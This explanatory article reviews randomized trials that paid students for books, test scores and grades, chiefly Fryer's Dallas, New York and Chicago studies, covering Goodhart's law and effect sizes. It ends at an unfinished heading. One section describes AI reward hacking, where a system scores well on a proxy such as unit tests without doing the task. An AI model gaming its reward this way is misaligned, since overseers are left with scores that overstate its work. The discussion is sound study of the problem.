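# Paying students for books, grades and test scores: which rewards were gamed, which produced learning, and what this implies for training AI systems

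## Rewarding a stand-in for learning: the problem and how the trials test it

Student incentive programs pay young people for things they do or achieve, such as reading a book, mastering a set of exercises, earning a good grade or passing an exam. Milder forms of the practice are old. Pizza Hut's Book It! program, which rewarded American schoolchildren with small pizzas for reading, had run for 25 years when the economist Roland Fryer noted in *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* that nobody had credibly evaluated it. Since the early 2000s, economists have tested cash versions in randomized trials in schools in the United States, Mexico, Kenya and India, and among college students. The results vary considerably between trials.

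A school that pays students wants them to learn, but it can pay only for something it can count. It therefore uses a proxy reward, a payment tied to something measurable that usually accompanies learning. A student who passes a quiz on a book has usually read it, but a friend's summary is sometimes enough to pass. Gaming means raising the rewarded measure in ways that do not produce what the measure stands for. It need not involve dishonesty, since a student who signs up for the course with the most lenient grader breaks no rule.

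Programs also differ in what they pay for. Input incentives pay for activities that the school believes will cause learning, such as reading a book or mastering an exercise, while output incentives pay for results, such as exam scores or course grades. A school that pays for books assumes that reading more of them improves reading. A school that pays for scores leaves the method to the students, so it assumes that they know how to turn effort into higher scores. Economists call the relation between what students do and how much they learn the education production function, and a twelve-year-old may understand it only vaguely.

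Economists estimate the return to an additional year of schooling at roughly ten percent, but students receive that money years after they do the homework. Many people show present bias, which means that they give extra weight to immediate rewards and costs. The economic case for paying students is that a small payment this month might offset this bias. Fryer also considers two less hopeful predictions. Payment will change little if students lack good teachers, engaged parents or the knowledge of how to turn effort into achievement. Payment could also do harm if, as some psychologists argue, outside rewards weaken intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a thing for its own sake. It is unclear from theory alone which of these effects is largest.

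### Goodhart's law

The general worry about proxy rewards is known as Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far shown the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and those for the measures chosen as targets had broken down the most. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. His first version of the law was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the line was a humorous aside based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The wording that most people now quote comes from *'Improving ratings'*, the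 anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

When nobody pays students, those who pass the quiz have usually read the book, because hardly anyone has a reason to pass without reading it. Paying students to pass gives them that reason. Goodhart also points out that the people who set the target want to report a success, so they may hold back from acting when they notice manipulation. A school that has announced a reward program, for example, has some motive to overlook copying.

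The law describes a tendency, but it doesn't specify how much a given payment weakens the link between the measure and learning. Even if the measure becomes less reliable, students can still learn more than they would have without the money. Experiments are needed to measure both effects.

### Five responses to a reward

Students can respond to an offer of payment in at least five ways:

- Real learning: a pupil paid to practice fractions practices them, and can then do fractions on any test.
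- No response: a pupil would like the money for a better grade, has no idea how to get one, and carries on as before.
- Effort diversion: a pupil does the paid mathematics exercises in the hour that used to go to reading.
- Higher test-day effort only: a pupil who hears of a prize as the test begins checks every answer, knowing no more than the day before.
- Cheating or picking easier work: a pupil copies from a neighbor, or takes the thinnest book on the shelf to collect the same payment.

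All five can occur in one classroom, and one student can combine several. Effort diversion often accompanies real learning in the paid subject, while students lose ground in another. In Houston, for example, paying for mathematics exercises lowered reading scores. Higher test-day effort is harder to classify. It fits the definition of gaming because the score rises without any added learning, but the student has done nothing wrong, and a test taken seriously may measure what the student knows more accurately.

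The list omits damage to intrinsic motivation because it is a possible cause of students' behavior, not a way to earn the reward. If the damage occurs, students should put less effort into unpaid work, especially after the payments stop.

### How to read a trial

In a randomized trial, chance decides who is offered a reward. The two groups then differ only by chance in ability, family income and everything else, so a later gap in scores that is too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the offer. Researchers can randomize individual students or whole schools. Fryer, whose trials ran in Dallas, New York and Chicago, randomized schools because rewarding only some children in a grade was politically sensitive, and because teachers might have compensated the unpaid children with treats, which the researchers could not have observed.

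Randomly assigning whole schools instead of individual pupils makes the estimated effect less precise. Pupils in one school share teachers and neighborhoods, so their scores tend to be similar, and each extra pupil from the same school adds less information than a pupil from another school would. A training exercise from J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, describes the usual measure of this similarity, the intra-cluster correlation (ρ), which is how alike scores are within a school relative to the spread among all students. With *m* pupils in each school, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For 40 schools of 100 pupils each and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 10.9, so the 4,000 pupils provide roughly as much information as 367 pupils assigned individually. Controlling for earlier test scores recovers some of the lost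 precision.

Not everyone who gets an offer takes it up. Some parents never return the consent form. The intent-to-treat effect is the difference between everyone offered the reward and everyone not offered it, whether or not they took part. Fryer estimates it with a regression, which in simplified notation is

achievement = α + π*Z* + β*X* + γ*W* + ε

Here *Z* is 1 if the student's school won the draw and 0 if it did not, *X* is the student's characteristics from before the trial, such as earlier scores, *W* is the school's characteristics, and ε is the error term. The intent-to-treat effect is π. Comparing only the students who signed up with the control group would undo the randomization, because keener students are more likely to sign up. Fryer also preferred π because teachers in paid schools may have taught with more focus, which would have affected students who never enrolled.

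Test scales are arbitrary, so researchers divide the difference in average scores by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores among students, and write the result in units of σ. Matthew Kraft's *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (2020) illustrates the size of this unit. Intensive daily tutoring in distressed Chicago high schools raised the mathematics scores of students who received it by 0.23σ, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 59th, or from the 10th to the 15th. By fifth grade, students gain about 0.40σ or less over a school year. Only 41 percent of the students offered tutoring took it up, and the effect of the offer (the intent-to-treat effect) was 0.13σ. The 0.23σ effect becomes 0.19σ when measured against the wider spread of scores in the whole country.

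Across 747 randomized trials of education programs, Kraft finds a median effect of 0.10σ, and proposes calling effects below 0.05σ small and effects of 0.20σ or more large. In a later article, *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (2023), Kraft reports that 36 percent of effects are below 0.05σ. Many textbooks still call 0.2σ small, 0.5σ medium and 0.8σ large, but these thresholds are a poor guide to schools because the psychologist Jacob Cohen took them from a handful of laboratory experiments, mostly on undergraduates. The median effect is 0.03σ in trials with more than 2,000 students and 0.24σ in those with 100 or fewer, partly because small trials with disappointing results tend to go unpublished. The Center for Global Development, a policy research institute, describes the trials in Kraft's collection as coming from high-income countries, so the cut-offs are a less reliable guide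 to results from Mexico, Kenya or India.

Chance in the draw also affects every estimate, and the standard error measures how much. Fryer estimates that paying students to read books in Dallas raised reading scores by 0.012σ, with a standard error of 0.069σ. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −0.12σ to 0.15σ. It includes zero, so the effect is not statistically significant, but it also includes 0.10σ, the median effect in Kraft's collection. The Dallas estimate is therefore compatible with some harm, no effect, or a gain as large as a typical education program's. With a standard error of 0.02σ, the interval would have run from −0.03σ to 0.05σ, which would have ruled out nearly everything except a small effect.

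Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent and report the minimum detectable effect, which J-PAL defines as the smallest true effect that would give a significant estimate with the chosen probability. At 80 percent power and the usual 5 percent significance level, this effect is about 2.8 standard errors. Fryer planned the trials to detect 0.15σ, but the standard error for reading in Dallas implies a minimum closer to 0.19σ, which is nearly large by Kraft's standards. J-PAL's *Essentials of Sample Size and Power* (2023) warns that readers may mistake the "absence of evidence" from an underpowered study for "evidence of absence".

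### Why an unrewarded test matters

Four of the five responses could raise the rewarded measure. To tell them apart, researchers add an unrewarded test of the same skill. Fryer's main results all come from such tests.

| Response | Rewarded measure | Unrewarded test of the same skill | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real learning | Up | Up | No loss |
| No response | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Effort diversion | Up | Often up | Down |
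| Higher test-day effort only | Up | Flat | Flat |
| Cheating or picking easier work | Up | Flat | Flat |

These are the patterns to expect if one response dominates. Two of the rows are identical, so researchers cannot tell from flat scores on an unrewarded test whether a student tried harder on the day or copied. They need other evidence, such as suspicious matches between neighbors' answers or results from a prize announced too late for anyone to study. They can detect effort diversion only if they also test the subjects that earned no reward.

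Gaps between high-stakes and low-stakes tests also appear when the pressure is on schools and students are not paid. *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction*, from ASCD, an American association of educators, argues that gains on state accountability tests do not seem to carry over to tests with less at stake. It cites Brian Jacob's analysis of Chicago's public schools between 1993 and 2000, when mathematics achievement rose by 0.30 standard deviations.

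A smaller gain on the unrewarded test than on the rewarded one is weak evidence of gaming. Kraft reports that effects on specialized tests, closely matched to what a program taught, are often two to four times as large as effects on broad state tests, even in programs that pay nobody. Narrow knowledge is easier to teach than general skill, so some shrinkage is normal even when students have learned honestly. No gain at all on the unrewarded test is more suspicious, provided the trial had enough statistical power to detect a gain of reasonable size.

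### The same measurement problem in AI

Developers of AI systems also have to reward something they can measure. Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts and making high-scoring behavior more likely. The score is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true goal. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests, small automatic checks on a program, as a proxy for working code. Developers can score the steps of the work (a process reward) or only the final result (an outcome reward), a choice that resembles the one between input and output incentives. The AI counterpart of gaming is reward hacking, in which the system scores well on the training signal without doing the intended task. NIST, the US standards agency, says that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent it. *Specification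 gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a student copying homework answers instead of learning the material. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a flawed reward from a loosely constrained environment. In a school, the first would be paying for the wrong thing and the second would be leaving the answer key where students can see it. A proxy is hackable if some change in behavior raises the proxy and lowers the true goal. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, that when the range of possible behaviors is broad enough, every proxy is hackable unless it rates all behaviors alike or ranks them exactly as the true goal does. When the behaviors are finite in number, a useful proxy that nobody can hack does exist, apart from degenerate cases.

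## Dallas: two dollars for each book read

In the 2007–08 school year, second graders at 21 elementary schools in Dallas could earn $2 for each book they read. Forty-two schools had volunteered for Fryer's trial, and half were randomly chosen to run the program. More than 90 percent of the district's students were Hispanic or black, about 80 percent qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, and roughly a quarter had limited English. The results cover 3,718 second graders across both groups of schools.

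The trial grew out of Earning by Learning, a local program that had paid children small sums to read since 1996. In an earlier pilot, Fryer's team used a lottery within classrooms to choose which children to pay, and teachers compensated the children who weren't chosen.

Children chose books at their own reading level from the library or classroom and read them in their own time. The program paid for up to 20 books a semester, so a child could earn at most $80 in the year. Checks went out in October, December and March. The team had hoped to pay every two weeks, because children tend to give too much weight to immediate rewards, but handing out thousands of checks took too much of the schools' time, and families might not have bothered to cash very small ones.

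Students earned $13.81 on average, the reward for about seven books. This average seems to include fourth graders at the same schools, because the program paid out $42,800, which is enough to pay about 3,100 children $13.81 each, and the paid schools had well under 3,100 second graders. The second graders read about twelve books each.

### What the quiz could verify

To earn the $2, a child had to score at least 80 percent on a computer quiz about the book. The quizzes came from Accelerated Reader, a commercial program that has short multiple-choice quizzes on some 80,000 books. To guard against cheating, Fryer's team had children take the quizzes on computers in the school library and allowed only one attempt per book, unless something like a fire drill or a power cut interrupted the quiz.

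Passing the quiz is good evidence that whoever took it knew what happens in the book, but weaker evidence that the child had read it. Children also earned the same $2 for a short book as for a long one.

Pupils elsewhere have described gaming these quizzes. For *Student Attitudes Toward Accelerated Reader*, Smith and Westberg (2011) held focus groups in five schools where children in grades 3 to 8 earned points for passing and prizes for reaching a target. One fifth grader said classmates knew each other's PINs and took quizzes for one another when someone needed points. Others said children commonly wrote down the questions afterward and passed them to friends. Several children took quizzes on books they knew only as films, and two fourth graders had tried quizzes on unread books for the fun of seeing whether they could pass. Smith and Westberg also mention capable readers who chose books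 far below their level to collect points, drawing on their own conversations and a few earlier studies.

These are anecdotes from groups of eight to ten children whom teachers had picked, so they show that such gaming happens but not how often. The Dallas precautions would have stopped some of it, because taking a quiz for a friend is riskier in a library, where an adult may be watching. But limiting students to one attempt would not stop a friend who had already taken the quiz from telling them the questions. Fryer used the district's own tests in May as the unrewarded test.

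### A gain in English and a possible loss in Spanish

The overall reading effect of 0.012σ is an average across two different tests. Children in regular classes took the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills in English, while those in bilingual classes took Logramos, a Spanish test that is not a translation of the Iowa one. Fryer's separate estimates point in opposite directions:

| Language of test | Effect on reading | Standard error | 95 percent interval | Books read by paid children | Of these, in English |
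|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +0.173σ | 0.069 | 0.04 to 0.31 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Spanish | −0.118σ | 0.104 | −0.32 to 0.09 | 15.3 | 6.4 |

The gain in English is statistically significant and the loss in Spanish is not. Dividing the children by whether they were still learning English, whatever test they took, gives a similar contrast: +0.221σ for those who were not and −0.164σ for those who were. (A World Bank blog post on paid reading attaches the 0.22σ to children tested in English, which slightly overstates their gain.)

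Chance could explain the gap between the two estimates, but it is not the most likely explanation. Researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find a significant result by luck, but this split had an obvious justification because the children took different tests. The gap of 0.29σ is about 2.3 standard errors, assuming the estimates are independent, and Fryer reports that the pattern held after corrections for multiple comparisons.

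Some other evidence also suggests a real gain among the children tested in English. Fryer's 2010 working paper reports that the report-card grades of those who took part rose by 0.31σ, although their teachers knew about the program and may have graded them more generously. A year after the payments ended, the reading effect had fallen by half, to 0.088σ, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. To check for damage to intrinsic motivation, the study used a questionnaire on how much the children enjoyed their work, which showed no significant change in either language group.

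The Accelerated Reader software could have caused part of the gain, because the schools where students were paid also received it. This is less of a worry because Fryer found two experiments on the software that met the US Education Department's standards, and neither showed a clear benefit.

The loss in Spanish is harder to explain. Fryer's tentative answer is that English books crowded out academic Spanish, the formal language of school texts and tests. Three observations fit this idea:

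- The harm fell on the weakest readers. Among participants in the bottom third on the Spanish test, comprehension dropped by 0.370σ and vocabulary by 0.559σ, while the effects for everyone else were close to zero.
- All bilingual classes had 90 percent of their lessons in Spanish, but struggling pupils received more intensive Spanish teaching, which English reading may have disrupted.
- Other research suggests that introducing English to children who are struggling in Spanish can set back their academic Spanish, though not their conversation.

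If Fryer is right, the program diverted effort within a single subject, from reading in Spanish to reading in English. The trial can't confirm this because Fryer could not find out how many books children in the control schools read in either language. The paid bilingual children read 8.9 books in Spanish, but they might have read more or fewer without the program. If they would have read fewer, English books did not displace Spanish ones, and any loss must have come from mixing the two languages. Fryer says a proper test would require another experiment that pays children to read in Spanish. There may also have been no lasting loss, since a year later the Spanish-tested children from the paid schools scored almost exactly the same as those from the control schools.

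The missing count also makes the English gain harder to explain. Without a comparison, we cannot tell how many of a second grader's twelve books were due to the money.

### How the conclusion changed between 2010 and 2011

In the 2010 working paper, Fryer concluded from experiments in four cities that payments raise achievement when schools pay for inputs and are ineffective when schools pay for outputs. Dallas and Washington, DC, paid for inputs. New York paid for test scores and Chicago for course grades, and neither city saw a gain on tests. In his 2011 article of the same title, Fryer omitted Washington and described the effect on state test scores as "statistically zero" in every city.

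The results for the Dallas children barely changed between the two versions. The estimate for those tested in English was 0.180σ in reading comprehension in 2010 and 0.173σ in reading in 2011. The versions differ mainly in how Fryer averaged the results. In 2010 he kept the English and Spanish tests apart, explaining in a footnote that the score distributions were "too different to consider these results together". In 2011 he moved the separate estimates to the subgroup analysis and pooled the tests for the main result, so the gain on the English tests and the loss on the Spanish tests nearly cancelled out.

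Leaving out Washington removed the only other support for the claim about inputs, and that support had been weak. Middle-school students there earned money for attendance, good behavior and three other things that each school chose, such as homework. The estimated reading gain was 0.152σ with a standard error of 0.092, just short of significance. Without statistical adjustments, the estimate fell to −0.041σ, because randomly assigning only 34 schools had produced two groups that differed from the start.

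The What Works Clearinghouse, the US Education Department's service for grading research, described the Dallas results more cautiously than the abstract of Fryer's working paper did. Its *WWC Quick Review of the Report "Financial Incentives and Student Achievement"* (2010) counted six reading outcomes, three in each language group. Only two effects were significant, a rise in comprehension among the English speakers and a fall in vocabulary among the Spanish speakers. The reviewers considered the trial well run but could not tell how many students had left the schools during the year. In 2011 Fryer reported little sign that children in the Dallas treatment and control groups had dropped out of the data at different rates.

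Paying for books probably improved the reading of children tested in English, though the trial measured the gain imprecisely, and it may have hurt the weakest readers of Spanish. Both versions' headlines claim more than these data support. The results don't show that input incentives beat output incentives in general, because the evidence for inputs comes from one grade in one city. Comparing Dallas with New York or Chicago also means comparing children of different ages who took different tests and were offered different sums. Fryer concedes in 2011 that such comparisons are speculative.

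The average effect was statistically zero for Dallas's mix of languages, but that average describes neither group of children well. The program may still have been worth the money. It cost so little that, by Fryer's calculation, an effect of just 0.0006σ would have earned a 5 percent return, and no trial of this size could detect an effect so small. The abstract of Fryer's working paper is still on the research site SSRN, so a reader who looks up the title can easily accept the 2010 claim.

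### Other trials of rewarded reading

*Information, Non-Financial Incentives, and Student Achievement* (Fryer 2016) describes a later trial that gave students less reason to choose short books than the Dallas payments did. The trial included 1,907 sixth and seventh graders in Oklahoma City. One group received free cell phones and earned calling and texting credits by passing Accelerated Reader quizzes. The credits depended on a book's length and difficulty, so seventy books at the level of Dr. Seuss were worth about as much as three the size of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. However, students could take the quizzes at home, unsupervised.

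At the end of the year, the rewards had produced no significant change in state test scores or attendance, though the estimates did not rule out small to moderate gains. Four years later, students from this group who took the ACT, a college entrance exam, did better on its English section than those from the control group. The reading rewards probably weren't the reason, because English scores rose by almost the same amount in another group that had received phones and daily text messages about the value of education but no reward for reading.

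*Motivation and Incentives in Education* (Guryan, Kim and Park, 2015) describes a summer reading trial that counted the books read by children with and without rewards, which the Dallas study did not do. The researchers randomly divided children about to enter fourth or fifth grade, in nine schools in the northeastern United States, into three groups. The first received ten books by mail over the summer, one a week. The second received the books and could also earn points toward prizes such as board games or a scooter, worth about $5 per book. The third got its books only in the fall. To earn the points, a child had to mail back a postcard naming the book and a favorite part, which is much easier to fake than passing a quiz. But the researchers measured reading with a separate survey, in which all the children listed the titles they had read.

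Children who were offered prizes read 4.4 of the mailed books, while those who received the books alone read 3.1. They also read more books in total that summer, 6.3 against 5.5, but this difference was not statistically significant. Roughly half of the response to the prizes therefore came from children reading books that earned prizes in place of books that didn't. In Dallas, counting passed quizzes would have missed any such switching.

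On average, neither the books nor the prizes improved reading comprehension. The prizes also seemed to work better on children who already liked to read, which is a problem for a policy meant to reach those who don't. This was clearest among children whose books suited their reading level, and the keener readers in that group also improved in comprehension. Guryan and colleagues treat this result cautiously because the mismatches between books and reading levels were accidental. Their book fair offered too narrow a range of books, so most weak readers received books that were too hard and most strong readers received books that were too easy.

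How carefully children read may also matter. In *Does Reading During the Summer Build Reading Skills?*, Guryan, Kim and Quinn studied a program that mailed books to second and third graders from 463 classrooms. They found evidence that reading more books improves comprehension, particularly when children read closely enough to answer basic questions about them. Passing a quiz like the one in Dallas takes about that much attention, unless the child can pass it without reading the book.

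## New York and Chicago: cash for test scores and course grades

In two other trials, Fryer paid students for results, using test scores in New York and course grades in Chicago. Simple economic theory favors this approach because it assumes that students know which kinds of study help them most. Each student can then choose what to do, such as working through more practice problems or asking the teacher for help. Paying for a single activity steers everyone toward it, including students who would learn more from something else.

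### Ten paid tests in New York

The New York results cover 15,883 fourth and seventh graders in 121 schools, about nine in ten of them eligible for free lunches. The program ran in 63 of the schools, chosen at random. During 2008–09, students there could earn money on ten tests, half in reading and half in mathematics. Fourth graders received $5 for finishing a test and $25 for a perfect score, with payment rising linearly in between. Seventh graders received twice as much. Over the year, fourth graders earned $139.43 on average and seventh graders $231.55, including the $50 or $100 paid to anyone who finished all ten tests.

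Four of the tests were on paper and resembled the state exam. The other six were adaptive computer tests, in which each question depends on the student's previous answers. Fryer's team chose computerized tests partly because it feared that administrators in poor schools might cheat to help students earn more. It also avoided tests written by school staff, since schools could have changed the difficulty once money depended on the scores.

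Students earned nothing for their state test scores, so these served as the unrewarded measure. The table shows the effect of offering payment on the state tests and on the last paid test, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Test | Fourth grade | Seventh grade |
|---|---|---|
| State reading test, unpaid | −0.026σ (0.034) | 0.004σ (0.017) |
| State mathematics test, unpaid | 0.062σ (0.047) | −0.031σ (0.037) |
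| June reading test, paid | −0.068σ (0.044) | −0.053σ (0.046) |
| June mathematics test, paid | −0.057σ (0.052) | −0.115σ (0.047) |

None of the state results differs significantly from zero. (The introduction to Fryer's article assigns the two seventh-grade figures to the wrong subjects.) Some of these results are much more informative than the Dallas estimates. The 95 percent interval for seventh-grade reading runs from −0.03σ to 0.04σ, which is consistent only with a small effect or none. The interval for fourth-grade mathematics runs from −0.03σ to 0.15σ, which doesn't rule out a gain larger than a typical education program's.

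About a quarter of the students in the paid schools never signed up, and seven control schools also ran the program, mostly because they taught both grades and their principals wanted both included. The 2010 working paper adjusts for both problems and estimates an effect on reading of 0.033σ for seventh graders who took part, with an interval from about −0.03σ to 0.10σ.

The state tests were in January and March, so the payments had only part of a school year to work. That can't explain the lack of gains on the paid tests, because the last of them was given on the final day of the trial. Fryer could compare the paid and control schools on four paid tests in each grade, and none of the eight estimates is positive. Only the drop of 0.115σ in seventh-grade mathematics is clearly significant. One such result out of eight is weak evidence that the payments did harm, but none of the eight confidence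 intervals extends above 0.07σ.

So students in New York did not respond to the payments, since even copying or extra effort on test day would have raised the scores they were paid for. Fryer also found no improvement in grades or behavior, and attendance among seventh graders may have fallen slightly.

### Course grades in Chicago

In Chicago, Fryer's team hoped that paying students for grades would lead them to earn more credits and eventually graduate. The district's data showed that ninth graders who earned more credits were more likely to graduate. But nobody had paid those students, so Goodhart's objection applied: the link might not hold once students were paid for grades.

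To limit costs, the team took the forty smallest of seventy volunteer high schools and randomly chose twenty to run the program. Every five weeks, ninth graders in those schools received grades in English, mathematics, science, social science and gym. The team included gym because about 22 percent of ninth graders had failed it the year before. An A earned $50, a B $35, a C $20 and a D nothing. Students who failed any of the five courses received no money for that period until they made up the course, so a student with four Bs and an F had $140 withheld. The program paid half of all earnings right away and held the rest until graduation. Students earned $695.61 on average.

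| Outcome | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Course grades | 0.093σ | 0.057 |
| Attendance | 0.152σ | 0.082 |
| Credits attempted | 0.907 | 0.535 |
| Credits earned | 1.979 | 1.169 |
| Later reading test, unpaid | −0.006σ | 0.028 |
| Later mathematics test, unpaid | −0.010σ | 0.023 |

The first four effects are marginally significant. If the payments did nothing, chance would produce an effect at least as large as each of these 6 to 10 percent of the time. A typical course was worth four credits, so students in the paid schools passed about half a course more than the others but attempted only about a quarter of a course more. Taken at face value, this means at least half of the added credits came from courses that students would otherwise have failed.

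There is no sign that students neglected unpaid courses. Fryer gives a second estimate for grades, 0.079σ. One of his two estimates covers all courses and the other covers only paid courses, and they are nearly equal. But paid courses probably filled most of a ninth grader's timetable, so the estimates might be close even if students had neglected the rest.

Scores did not change on the unrewarded test, PLAN, a practice version of the ACT college entrance exam. The simplest reading is that grades rose without any learning. Teachers have discretion over grades, which is why Fryer preferred the test as a measure. Teachers in schools that paid students also had a motive for leniency, because an F could cost a student the money from four other courses. But lenient grading can't explain why attendance rose, so at least some students seem to have changed their behavior.

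Thirteen students in two focus groups told the researchers that they came to school more, listened more in class and handed in more homework. Fryer thinks such habits can turn a failing grade into a bare pass but are unlikely to raise test scores. Whether that counts as gaming depends on what the grade is meant to reward. Many teachers mean a passing grade to reward attendance and homework, and for a district worried about dropouts, the pass is also valuable in itself.

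PLAN was also poorly suited to detecting new learning. It was only loosely related to what the courses taught, and students took it in the autumn of tenth grade, about four months after the program ended. Fryer would probably have detected a gain on PLAN as large as the gain in grades, because 0.093σ lies outside the intervals for both subjects. But real gains usually shrink on broad tests. By Kraft's ratios, a gain of 0.093σ in coursework might be only 0.02σ to 0.05σ on PLAN. The intervals extend to 0.05σ for reading and about 0.04σ for mathematics, so Fryer could easily have missed a gain of that size.

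Missing scores make the results even less certain. More than a quarter of the ninth graders never took PLAN, and students from the paid schools were six percent more likely to have a score. If the program kept some weak students enrolled who would otherwise have left, their scores would have lowered the paid schools' average and hidden part of any gain.

Most likely, the money brought some students to class more often and helped them pass, but they learned either very little or too little for this test to detect. Fryer published before these students reached the end of high school, so his results don't show whether more of them graduated. The district had planned a two-year trial but ended it after one year, saying it lacked money for new students.

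### What the students said

In New York, seven full-time researchers followed twelve students and their families and observed ten classrooms. They found that students were enthusiastic about the payments. At one school, students proposed new school laws as a lesson in how Congress works, and the winning proposal was to take paid tests every day.

After each of the ten tests, the researchers asked students what they could do to earn more on the next one. Every student found this hard to answer. Those who answered talked about test-taking habits, such as "reading the test questions more carefully", not racing to finish first, and checking that they had entered their answers correctly. Nobody mentioned studying harder, reading the textbook, doing homework or asking an adult for help, though one girl said it would be nice to have a tutor.

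Students in the Chicago focus groups said they tried harder at first but saw no improvement on their quizzes and tests, so they eventually stopped trying. One said that "classes were still hard after I tried doing my homework." Another answer was "I never thought about it," which a student gave when the researchers asked why they hadn't stayed after school, asked teachers for help or worked through the practice problems in their textbooks.

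### Four explanations

Fryer considers four reasons why paying students for results might fail when paying them to read seemed to work, at least for the Dallas children tested in English.

**Students don't know the production function.** A child in Dallas only had to know how to read a book, while a child in New York had to know what raises a test score. Fryer called this explanation the leading theory in 2010. The interviews support it directly, but they are thin evidence because the researchers followed only twelve students, and asking about the next test just after the last one invites answers about taking tests. High school students also ought to know more than fourth graders. As Aarons reports in *Merit Pay for Students Fails to Raise Scores, Study Finds* (2010), the economist Brian Jacob found the Chicago result surprising because high school students generally know what it takes to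 get better grades.

The Chicago focus groups partly support Jacob's explanation. The students knew they should attend class and do their homework, and for a while they did. When this brought no visible reward, they seem not to have known what else to try. To test this explanation directly, researchers could pay two groups of students for their scores and teach only one group how to study.

One possible explanation for the results is that students lack self-control. They may know what to do, but present bias keeps them from doing it. Payment delays in both cities were long enough for this bias to matter. New York students typically waited five to seven weeks after a test for their money, and Chicago students had to wait more than three years for half of theirs. But Dallas paid only three times a year, less often than either city, so Fryer's argument depends on how quickly students got feedback.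 Dallas children learned at once whether they had passed a quiz. However, Chicago teachers were probably giving students feedback on homework and quizzes almost daily, which weakens this version of the argument too.

Fryer proposes two better tests but ran neither. One is to measure students' patience beforehand and see whether the patient ones respond more to payment for results. The other is to test students every day and pay them on the spot. In a later experiment, which the Fordham Institute summarizes in *Better incentivizing student achievement*, paying students sooner did matter, but those students only had to concentrate for one test, which is easier than studying for five weeks.

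**Effort needs complementary inputs.** Extra work may improve results only with a good teacher, a decent curriculum or parents who can help, none of which a student controls. In New York, Fryer could check whether teachers mattered in this way, because the district had "value-added" scores for the teachers of about 43 percent of the students. A teacher's value-added is the difference between the students' actual gains and the gains a statistical model predicted. If effort helps only when the teaching is good, students with above-median teachers should have responded more to the money.

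| State test | Below-median teachers | Above-median teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade reading | 0.010σ (0.055) | −0.046σ (0.069) |
| Fourth-grade mathematics | 0.046σ (0.077) | 0.135σ (0.069) |
| Seventh-grade reading | −0.048σ (0.031) | −0.072σ (0.029) |
| Seventh-grade mathematics | −0.080σ (0.054) | −0.103σ (0.073) |

Only the fourth-grade mathematics result fits the prediction, and its gap is smaller than its standard error. In the other three rows, students with better teachers did slightly worse. The test does not cover parents, and the results by free-lunch status, a rough substitute for family circumstances, are inconsistent. Seventh graders from better-off families gained 0.138σ in reading while the rest did not gain, but in fourth grade the better-off students did worse in reading than the others.

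**Results are too unpredictable.** If students believe that scores depend mostly on luck, they have little reason to study. The adaptive tests may have encouraged this belief, because students who answered correctly soon got harder questions, sometimes on material their class had never covered. Some students complained to their teachers about this. Fryer also notes that paying for books, the most predictable reward, had the largest effect, followed by course grades and then test scores, the least predictable.

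That ranking is weaker than it looks, because three items fall into any given order one time in six by chance. The order also depends on the choice of results. It holds if you use the results for Dallas children tested in English and the paid grades in Chicago, but on the unrewarded mathematics tests, New York's fourth graders did better than Chicago's ninth graders. As Fryer himself says, unpredictable scores also don't explain why students ignored things that would raise their scores on average. If students ignored those things because they didn't know what affects the score, that is the first explanation again.

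The evidence doesn't single out any of the four explanations. The idea that students didn't know how to raise their scores or grades has the most direct support, mainly because the researchers asked students about it and had no comparable way to observe self-control or beliefs about luck.

### How much a better score paid

Perhaps the cities simply offered different amounts for the same improvement. To check, Fryer calculated how much a student would earn for a gain of 0.25σ:

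| Program | Earnings for a 0.25σ gain |
|---|---|
| New York, fourth grade | $13.66 |
| Dallas | $13.81 |
| Chicago | $31.84 |
| New York, seventh grade | $33.71 |

He concludes that Dallas, the only program with remotely positive results, paid the least for achievement, but by his own figures New York's fourth-grade program paid fifteen cents less. The Dallas figure also seems to measure something different. It equals the average payment per child, and children who took part and were tested in English gained about 0.25σ in reading comprehension, so it is probably what the program paid for a gain that had already happened. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that Dallas did better by paying more.

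It also suggests a fifth reason for the New York result, which is that the reward for improving was tiny. A fourth grader would have received $13.66 for a gain of 0.25σ, more than half a year of learning at about that age. The average fourth grader was already earning about ten times that. Raising the share of correct answers on a paper test by ten percentage points earned a fourth grader $2. Students who voted for paid tests every day may have understood the scheme quite well, since it paid them mostly for scores they would have reached anyway.

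In Chicago, raising one C to a B earned a student $15 more per report card, half of it paid years later. Raising an F to a D could release as much as $200, because an F held back the money from the other four courses. The gain in credits suggests that students responded where the rules paid most. A trial in a suburb south of Chicago fits this pattern. In *The Effect of Performance-Based Incentives on Educational Achievement*, Levitt, List and Sadoff paid ninth graders each month for meeting a standard that combined attendance, behavior, grades and test scores. The overall effects were modest, but students close to the threshold, who could earn the whole payment by improving a little, gained a great deal. They were still ahead a year after the payments ended, though the effect faded later. Chicago Booth's *Should We Pay Students for Good Grades?* warns that the effect may not last long enough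 to get some of them to graduation.

### Places where paying for results raised scores

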